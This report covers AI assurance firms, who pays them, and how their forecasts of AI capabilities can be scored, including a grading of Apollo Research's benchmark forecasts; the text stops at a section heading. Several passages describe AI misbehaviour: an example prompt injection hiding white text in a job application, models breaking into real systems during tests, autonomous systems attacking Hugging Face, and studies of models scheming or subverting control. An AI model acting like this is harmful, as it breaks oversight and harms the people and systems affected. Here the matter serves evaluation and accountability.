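# How well AI assurance firms have predicted AI capabilities and risks

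## What do AI assurance firms do, and who pays them?

AI assurance means checking an AI system, or the practices of the company that developed it, and reporting the result to someone who must decide whether to trust it. That person may be an employer choosing software, a government official, an underwriter, or a manager at the developer. Both specialist companies and large contractors sell these checks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Many assurance firms also publicly predict what AI will soon be able to do and which harms will follow.

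People in the field use its terms loosely. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) follows the UK government in defining assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. It counts audits and red-teaming as kinds of assurance, and notes that many people treat "audit" and "assurance" as synonyms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a sharper distinction from accounting. It treats an audit as one large part of assurance, which examines what a system produces, usually after release, and looks for breaches of rules. Assurance also covers the system's design and development, continues through its whole life, and aims to improve it.

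### Four checks on one product

Suppose an employer wants to buy a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates.

In a capability evaluation, the tester runs the program on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. For example, the program might rank 500 old job applications that experienced recruiters have already ranked, and the score might be the share of cases in which it agrees with them. The employer learns how well the program ranks those 500 applications, but may not learn how much the ranking changes when someone rewords the instructions. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations leave out this kind of variability.

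Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm. For example, a red-teamer might add a line of white text to a job application, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the program to rank that candidate first. If the trick works, the employer knows about a weakness and can demand a fix. If every trick fails, the system may still have weaknesses that these testers didn't find in the time they had.

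An auditor compares the program, or the employer's use of it, with criteria set beforehand. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, lets employers use such a program only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the program favours men and women, and members of different ethnic groups. A program with equal rates across all groups can pass the audit even if it ranks candidates badly.

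A certifier examines an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if the organisation conforms. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The employer would learn that the program's maker has procedures for assigning responsibility and assessing risk. The quality of the ranking is a separate matter, and a certified company can sell a poor program. Some certifiers hold accreditation, which means that an authorised body has formally recognised their competence to issue the certificate. (Groves and colleagues use "certification" differently, for the qualifications that individual assessors earn through training and examinations.)

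A fuller assurance process combines several of these. Kim and colleagues tried theirs on two working systems, a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interview the people responsible at each stage, from managers to users, and grade both the process and its results against a list of good practices.

### The suppliers

Most suppliers of these checks call themselves third parties, but the term has two meanings. Groves and colleagues reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and they call an auditor hired by the developer a second party. The industry uses the term more loosely for any assessor that is neither the developer nor the buyer, and the developer may well pay that assessor. For example, OpenAI described METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as "independent third party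 labs" in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

| Group | Examples | Who usually pays | Who reads the result | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers of frontier models | Apollo Research, Irregular, Gray Swan | The developer | The developer; the public sees a report or a summary | Model versions before release; lately some internal records |
| Sellers of red-teaming tools | HiddenLayer, Mindgard | The company that builds or uses an AI product | That company's security staff | The customer's own product |
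| Certifiers and auditors | Schellman, BABL AI | The company under examination | That company, its customers, sometimes a regulator | Documents, interviews, test records |
| Insurers that assess AI | Armilla | The company that wants cover | The underwriter | Whatever the applicant discloses, plus tests |
| Nonprofit evaluators | METR, Transluce | Mostly donors | The public and the developer | Much the same as commercial testers of frontier models |

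Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so firms that test these models have few possible clients. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people or work covertly against their developers, has been a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) since January 2026. According to Apollo Research (2026), the investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and the company has reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders and will reserve a second if the board grows. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research, and a separate product team sells software that monitors AI agents. It generally asks for a fair market fee for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the firm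 to refusing any pay that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, and any grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack. Its customers include Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Gilad (2026), in a Hebrew article for the same newspaper, named the venture investors Thrive Capital and Greenoaks as leaders of the funding round. Firms like Irregular supply the test environment as well as the assessment, and the environment can fail. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the test machines open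 to the internet while the models had been told they were offline. Gray Swan, the third tester in the table, is best known for public competitions in which outsiders try to make models misbehave.

HiddenLayer and Mindgard sell to a much wider market, since any company with a chatbot is a possible customer. Their software sends large numbers of attacks at the customer's product and records which ones succeed. The customer decides whether anyone else sees the results. Developers buy the firms that make such tools as well as their services. OpenAI, for example, has bought Promptfoo.

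Certifiers and auditors work more from paperwork and interviews. Schellman certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and BABL AI audits hiring tools like the one in the example above. The company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor, then shows the certificate or a summary to its customers, who may never see the full findings. Armilla assesses AI systems to arrange insurance against their failure. The underwriter who reads such an assessment has money at stake, because underwriters who underestimate the risk later pay the claims.

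### What access the testers of frontier models get

For several years, outside testers saw a model mainly in the weeks before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, its 2025 reasoning model, as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outsiders tested in GPT-5, including long stretches of autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

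Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this arrangement comes too late. Testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but a model can do damage inside the developer long before then. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. The problem arose long before there was a finished model to test. Apollo has a commercial interest in deeper and longer engagements, but its point about timing does not depend on it.

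After the attack, the heads of several developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a long period with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, named two companies, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting control, and whether OpenAI would notice if models tried to subvert it.

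The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

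The four also write for different readers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what its staff learn in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some lessons during the work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

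### The nonprofit comparison

METR and Transluce are nonprofits that do much the same work on the same companies' models, but the companies don't pay them for it. Their forecasts can therefore help show whether client payment biases those of commercial assurance firms. Payment is a plausible cause if only the firms' forecasts are biased in one direction. If the nonprofits' forecasts share that bias, the cause is more likely something that affects both groups, such as limited access or the difficulty of forecasting AI.

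Curi reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture, a commercial firm, as evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week project. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs, approves the staff who take part, and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete results.

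Refusing fees is stricter than the evaluators' own published minimum, which a flat fee can meet. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), developers should neither own nor govern their evaluators, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings.

However, the nonprofits are not a clean control group, because they can also have ties to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack,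 runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. These ties differ from a client's fee, since nobody is buying a report on their own product. But they can produce a shared outlook and a shared interest in the fortunes of AI companies, which comparing nonprofits with firms would not reveal.

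### The size of the market

The best official figures cover the United Kingdom. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. The number is an estimate from a study that the consultancy Frontier Economics published in May 2024, before the year was half over. Because it covers consulting and training as well as technical testing, and includes diversified firms and AI developers as well as specialists, it doesn't show how much money goes into testing frontier models.

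The UK government projects that the market could reach £18.8 billion of gross value added by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, a figure Karner and colleagues also cite. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce, minus the goods and services they use up in producing it.) To reach that figure, the market would have to grow about 30% a year from the 2024 estimate.

### Why the firms' predictions matter

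Much of the demand comes from organisations that cannot do the testing themselves. Karner and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers in British defence, policing and national security. Several interviewees described outside suppliers as "critical" to defence, which lacks the skills and resources to do all its own checking. When the police needed tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, they turned to the National Physical Laboratory, which hired a private company. Not every organisation has this shortage. One in the intelligence community does nearly all its assurance in-house and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. Most buyers are probably more like the police. Kim and colleagues observe that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own assurance process.

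Even a skilled regulator would have trouble assessing frontier models, because developers keep much of the evidence private. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them share their conclusions. Everyone else must rely on what the evaluators report.

A test result describes a system on the day of the test, but a department signing a three-year contract needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do in the third year. A regulator drafting rules for future models needs one too. The firms that ran the tests are an obvious source of such forecasts. If a firm understates a risk, safeguards arrive late, and if it overstates the risk, customers buy defences they do not need, sometimes from the same firm.

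## What counts as a prediction, and how can it be scored?

An assurance firm deserves credit for a correct prediction only if the prediction could have been wrong. Many statements that firms make about the future don't meet this standard, or meet it only after someone else adds a missing date, threshold or probability. The statements fall into four kinds: dated numerical forecasts, judgements of risk over a stated period, warnings without a date, and clean opinions.

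### Four kinds of statement

A dated numerical forecast gives a quantity and a deadline. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts from 421 people with what happened. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 62% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 82%, so the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. (These were individual volunteers, not assurance firms, though Apollo Research has also forecast benchmark scores.) Because a single figure is nearly always a little wrong, a careful forecaster adds a range, such as 50% to 75%, and the chance that the result will fall inside it.

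A judgement of risk over a stated period has a deadline but often no number. For example, the nonprofit METR has judged that further development of OpenAI's models would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. A disaster in that time would count heavily against the judgement without strictly refuting it, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Such judgements would be easier to score if evaluators said whether "low" means 1% or 10%, and if they named a level of ability that no model should reach in the period. A model that reached that level would prove the judgement wrong even if it did no harm.

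Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* contains a warning without a date. Models almost always failed the firm's hardest private hacking tasks until mid-2025, but by late autumn they succeeded about 60% of the time. Irregular warned that such gains could add up to real changes in how attackers break into systems, but acknowledged "genuine uncertainty about the timescales involved." Because the warning has no deadline, events can support it but cannot prove it wrong. If attacks have not changed after two years, they may still change in the third. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that attackers using it could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems." These findings give the warning some support, although they come from the same firm's tests.

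A clean opinion is an assessor's statement that it found no serious problem. Strictly, it describes the result of a test, but people who rely on it take it to imply that serious failures are unlikely. In December 2025, for example, Apollo Research judged GPT-5.2 "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming" in *Scheming research*, a page that lists the firm's findings on each model. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend. A catastrophe of that kind would discredit the opinion, as would a later test showing that GPT-5.2 had the capability all along.

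Small changes of wording can make a clean opinion much harder to refute. In July 2026 Apollo said that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. That statement would still be true if GPT-5.6 Sol caused a disaster, because it covers only what Apollo found, and the comparison models might be just as dangerous. The cautious wording may be a more honest account of what the tests can show, but it makes the opinion harder to score.

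Some findings are hard to classify. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 "falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool", which describes the model's present ability and gives only a weak indication of what attackers will do with it. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so a grader should record no opinion rather than a clearance or a warning.

### Resolution criteria, calibration and baselines

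A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, compares its criteria to a legal contract. Its guide for question writers gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in a named annual report on freedom. "AI attacks will become more sophisticated" is similarly too vague to score. "By 31 December 2027, a government agency will attribute a hospital's closure to an attack run by an AI agent" can be scored because it specifies an event, a deadline and a source for judging the outcome.

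Whether a prediction can be scored depends partly on the source used to resolve it. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, so the answers depended on OpenAI's decisions. That April, the company dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, and the question about persuasion could no longer be resolved. Predictions about frontier models often have this weakness because the developer or the testing firm holds most of the data.

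Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Checking calibration requires forecasts that state probabilities, and many of them. Distinguishing someone whose events happen 70% of the time from someone whose events happen 60% of the time takes roughly a hundred forecasts, and even then luck could mislead the grader. None of the statements from Irregular and Apollo quoted above contain probabilities. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) calls the production of calibrated confidence statements the "single most underdeveloped element" of current AI governance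 practice. The paper is promoting its own framework, in which calibration is central, but its criticism applies to these firms.

A forecaster also has to beat a simple baseline. The World Meteorological Organization's guide, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as the long-run average or the assumption that nothing will change. In the guide's invented example, a year of daily rain forecasts is right 83% of the time, but predicting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

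The problem is worse for rare events. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reanalyses some early American tornado predictions. Correct forecasts of "no tornado" vastly outnumber everything else, so the raw share of correct forecasts is almost meaningless. The forecasts were a 36% improvement over chance.

Few models cause catastrophes, so a firm that gave every model a clean opinion without testing any would be right most of the time, just as a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would be. A more useful comparison is whether models with clean opinions go on to cause less trouble than models the assessor had concerns about.

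### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Glenn Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2, because it counts the error on "it will happen" and the error on "it will not happen" separately.)

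Suppose three forecasters each consider the same three events, two of which then happen. Each gives the same probability to all three.

| Probability given | Event 1 (happens) | Event 2 (happens) | Event 3 (does not) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.277 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.227 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 90% was on the right side two times out of three but still scored worse than someone who always says 50%, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

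Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe, without overstating or understating their confidence. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

Three events are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If three independent events each had a 90% chance of happening, at least one would still not happen 27% of the time.

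The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Zero means the forecaster did as well as the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse. Against the 50% baseline, the forecaster who said 90% gets −0.11 and the one who said 60% gets 0.09.

Always saying 50% is a very weak baseline when events are rare. If something happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who says 2% every time will get a Brier score of about 0.02 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A low Brier score on forecasts of AI catastrophes would therefore be poor evidence of skill.

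### Hard cases

Metaculus annuls a conditional forecast, without scoring it, when its condition fails. For example, a firm might predict that no model will complete week-long projects by December unless a developer makes an algorithmic breakthrough. If the breakthrough comes in June, the forecast is annulled whatever happens in December. This is fair if outsiders can tell whether the condition failed. "If trends hold" is a poor condition because a forecaster who turns out wrong can always say that the trend broke. A grader should ask for a measurable condition, such as a maximum rate of improvement, and treat the forecast as unconditional if there is none. It also helps to publish how many forecasts were annulled, because advice from a firm whose conditions usually fail is of little use to a buyer, however good the rest of the firm's record looks.

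A good warning may prevent the harm it describes. During Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a common browser's JavaScript engine, among other targets. Irregular says it is disclosing the flaws to the parties responsible. If they repair the flaws and no attack follows, the warning could be wrongly scored as a false alarm. It is better to score whether the flaw exists and the model can exploit it, which evidence can settle, and to leave the harm unscored. A vendor could still excuse any failed warning by saying that its customers acted on it, so this excuse should count only when someone can point to a specific repair that followed the warning.

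The WMO guide says forecasters may reasonably predict fog at airports too often, because missing it has such serious consequences. A security firm could defend its false alarms in the same way, but it could also state the probability it actually believes, such as 10%, and let its customers decide whether that is high enough to act on.

Tests show only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better elicitation, the effort put into getting its best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Irregular attributes the jump on its hardest tasks partly to better models and partly to better software around them, so some of the ability may already have existed when scores were near zero. Faulty tasks can also hide ability. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person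 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, though METR warns that this correction is biased because it looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed.

A grader can mark "AI will reach 80% on this test by December" as right as soon as a sound test shows 80%. "AI will not reach 80%" can be marked right only provisionally, and the grader should reconsider if someone later gets 80% or more from a model that existed before the deadline.

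Finally, anyone who makes enough predictions will have some successes to advertise. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists eleven predictions, ten of them full hits and one a partial hit. The full record is much more mixed, as the same page acknowledges. The remedy is to decide which predictions count before anyone knows the outcomes, and then grade them all.

### The State of AI Report's public grading

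The State of AI Report publicly grades all its predictions, which makes it a useful example of how scoring can work. Its publisher, Air Street Capital, is a venture capital firm, not an assurance firm, so the report's record is not evidence of how well assurance firms predict.

Each annual report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following year's report marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and gives a one-line reason. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

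The State of AI Report counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true after its deadline. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report says that most of its misses were wrong about timing more than direction. A buyer with a three-year contract might forgive such errors, but a grader who did so could never fail a prediction, because it might still come true later.

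However, the authors grade themselves, and some of the grades in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which gives a reason for each one, are generous. One prediction was that a smaller image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The authors counted this as a hit based on a model that met neither condition, reaching 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. They gave a partial hit to a prediction about an investigation during the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." They say they never edit a prediction's wording, but according to the scorecard they later broadened one about a company acquiring a chip maker to "acquires or builds", and then counted it as a hit. If all three are counted as misses, a stricter standard than the authors' own, the hit rate falls to 45%, or 54% with half credit.

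These changes are modest, and outsiders can make them only because the authors publish their reasons. The lack of probabilities is a bigger limitation, because it rules out a Brier score or any check of calibration and makes 48% hard to interpret. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of their predictions concern unusual events. That is fair for a prediction that a particular merger will collapse. But some of the correct predictions were that little would change, for example that Nvidia's challengers would make no meaningful dent in its position. Anyone who assumed that the next year would be like the last would have got those right too.

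### Has anyone graded the assurance firms?

No one appears to have graded AI assurance firms in this way. The nearest equivalents are security companies' reviews of their own predictions, which are much looser than the State of AI Report. The *2025 security predictions retrospective* from Bugcrowd, a security-testing company, checks three predictions without criteria fixed in advance. It declares one of them "validated" after one year, although the prediction was about how people would look back on the period in ten years' time. Rapid7's *2025 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2025) gives no verdicts, and cites a customer's satisfaction with Rapid7's service as evidence for one prediction.

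Ignacio Sbampato, who used to oversee cybersecurity predictions at the security company ESET, doubts that they are meant as forecasts. In Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Predictions Are a Window into a Vendor's Roadmap and Business Priorities* (2026), he calls them too broad and too selective to be reliable, and advises reading them as a guide to what the vendor plans to sell.

An outside grader could still start with what the firms have published. Apollo's page is a convenient list because it includes both alarming findings and clean opinions. For the clean opinions, the grader would have to choose a period, perhaps a year from each model's release, and define a serious failure before looking at what happened. Undated warnings would need a separate list and would not count toward the hit rate. The results would be hits, partial hits and misses, with no Brier scores. There would be few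 of them, since Apollo's page has sixteen entries from August 2024 to July 2026, and Apollo declined to give an assessment in one.

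## How accurate were forecasts of benchmark scores?

Forecasts of scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, are much easier to grade than clean opinions, because anyone can later compare them with the best published result. In February 2025 Apollo Research published three such forecasts for January 2026. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) describe the work in full, and Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) summarises it. The team came from Apollo and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

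Apollo was still working under a nonprofit sponsor at the time and became a company eleven months later, so these forecasts don't count towards the record of commercial firms. They also can't show how well other testers forecast. But the people who made them test frontier models for a living, and they published enough detail to show where the errors came from. There is also a good comparison. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and covered the same three benchmarks:

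- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest.
- RE-Bench, from the nonprofit METR, has seven research problems in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Scores can exceed 1.

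### From release date to benchmark score

Apollo's method begins by predicting a model's Elo rating from its release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. As in chess, each win or loss moves the rating. The ratings of the best models had risen over time in nearly a straight line:

z = cx + d

Here x is the release date, z is the Elo rating, and c and d are numbers chosen to fit the data. The team fitted the line only to frontier models, which they defined as models that no earlier model had outscored.

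An S-curve then converts the Elo rating into a benchmark score:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gz + h)))

Here y is the score, and g and h are again chosen to fit the data, this time from every model with a score. The curve is nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again close to 100%. (For RE-Bench the team set the ceiling at 1.67, an estimate of the best achievable score.)

For example, suppose that the best Elo rating rises by 80 points a year, and that each 80-point rise triples a model's odds of solving a task. If models now solve 25% of the tasks, or one success for every three failures, they will solve 50% after a year, 75% after two years and 90% after three. The yearly gain shrinks near the top even though the Elo rating keeps rising at the same rate.

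Substituting the first equation into the second gives another S-curve, with the release date as its input. The team could have fitted that curve directly to the scores, but using Elo ratings as an intermediate step lets them use more data, because many more models have Elo ratings than have scores on a given benchmark for agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own).

However, Elo measures which chat answers people prefer, which is an imperfect guide to how well a model works as an agent. In Apollo's own tests, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical Elo ratings (1285 and 1284), but GPT-4o solved 21% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and Claude solved 33%.

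### The backtest

The team tested six forecasting methods on past results. They took 38 models with scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and sorted them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth.

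The table gives each method's root mean squared error on frontier models. This is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and result, so an error of 0.10 means a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

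PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results across several benchmarks, gave the smallest error. But it requires scores on all those benchmarks, which many frontier models lack, so the team chose Elo, which had the second-smallest error.

The backtest is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts were for eleven months ahead, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. None of the six tests involved agents. The method's error on Cybench or RE-Bench would therefore probably be larger than the backtest's 0.095.

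### Low and high elicitation

Apollo made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on two of the benchmarks. The low-elicitation forecasts used only Apollo's own tests, in which 17 models used a simple program that gave them two command lines, a file editor and at most 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had tuned their prompts and tools to the benchmark or paid for more computing. This tuning can affect scores as much as the choice of model does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Apollo's simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

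For January 2026, Apollo forecast scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, it forecast 55% and 66%. It made no high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because no one had published suitable data. Apollo relied on METR's scores for eight models, and METR had put little effort into elicitation.

### How the forecasts turned out

The high-elicitation forecasts are the fair ones to grade because the outcome is the best score anyone achieved. The results below are those Epoch AI used to settle the survey. Apollo's figures, including the one for RE-Bench, are for January 2026, and the survey's are for the end of 2025. The errors, calculated for this report, are the forecast minus the result.

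| Benchmark | Apollo | Survey median | Result | Apollo's error | Survey's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | +6 points | +7 points |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | −16 points | −20 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) | −0.40 | −0.03 |

Apollo's forecasts were more accurate than a baseline that assumed the best scores would not change. That baseline would have been 19 points too low on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score at the time was 62.2%, and 37 points too low on Cybench, where it was 45%. On RE-Bench, the baseline would have missed by 0.52, and Apollo did only a little better.

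The RE-Bench result comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google left out two tasks that need internet access, although the survey had asked about all seven. The missing tasks could have moved the average either way, so it is less certain that the survey's forecast was nearly perfect. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero on both, its average would have been 0.81, still above Apollo's forecast.

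The survey also asked about two other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 25%, far above the previous record of 2%. The median's accuracy was partly luck, because forecasts made before the announcement were much too low and those made afterwards were slightly too high. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, but the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

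Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time for both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. These are good figures, though respondents often had the same information and so tended to be right or wrong together.

Apollo's best guess was that agents would score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% chance of the date falling between August 2025 and May 2033. On the five tasks that Google ran, agents had reached that score by November 2025. That is inside the range, but it is only weak evidence of accuracy because the range spans almost eight years.

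The Cybench range was narrower. Apollo expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a range from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, solved all 35 tasks in the version Anthropic runs, according to *Cybench*, an online set of notes on Anthropic's test results. It would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark even if it had failed the other five tasks, so it very probably passed 90%, at or before the very start of Apollo's range. Apollo calculated its ranges by refitting its curves to 10,000 random resamples of the same data. This measures how much the forecast depends on which models were in the sample, but it can't account for a change in how developers build models.

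### Why was coding too high?

Apollo's error on coding was smaller than the typical error in the backtest, so it may need no special explanation. But other forecasters also overestimated progress on coding. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

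One possible cause is that the benchmark is partly broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In one case, the tests required a function whose name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

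That amounts to about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, just above the actual result. Apollo's S-curve had a ceiling of 100%, and with a ceiling of 84% it could not have forecast 87%.

Epoch AI doubts that flaws explain the result, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and the models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems. But the two findings are compatible, because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a flawed test that a better programmer would fail. The flaws therefore lower scores without setting a firm limit on them, and it is hard to fault a forecast for missing by six points on such a benchmark.

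Some survey respondents may also have started from a score that was too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues say this was the best of five attempts at each problem, while the survey's rules allowed only one. Others started too low, from an older record of 55%, so the net effect is unclear.

### Why was hacking too low?

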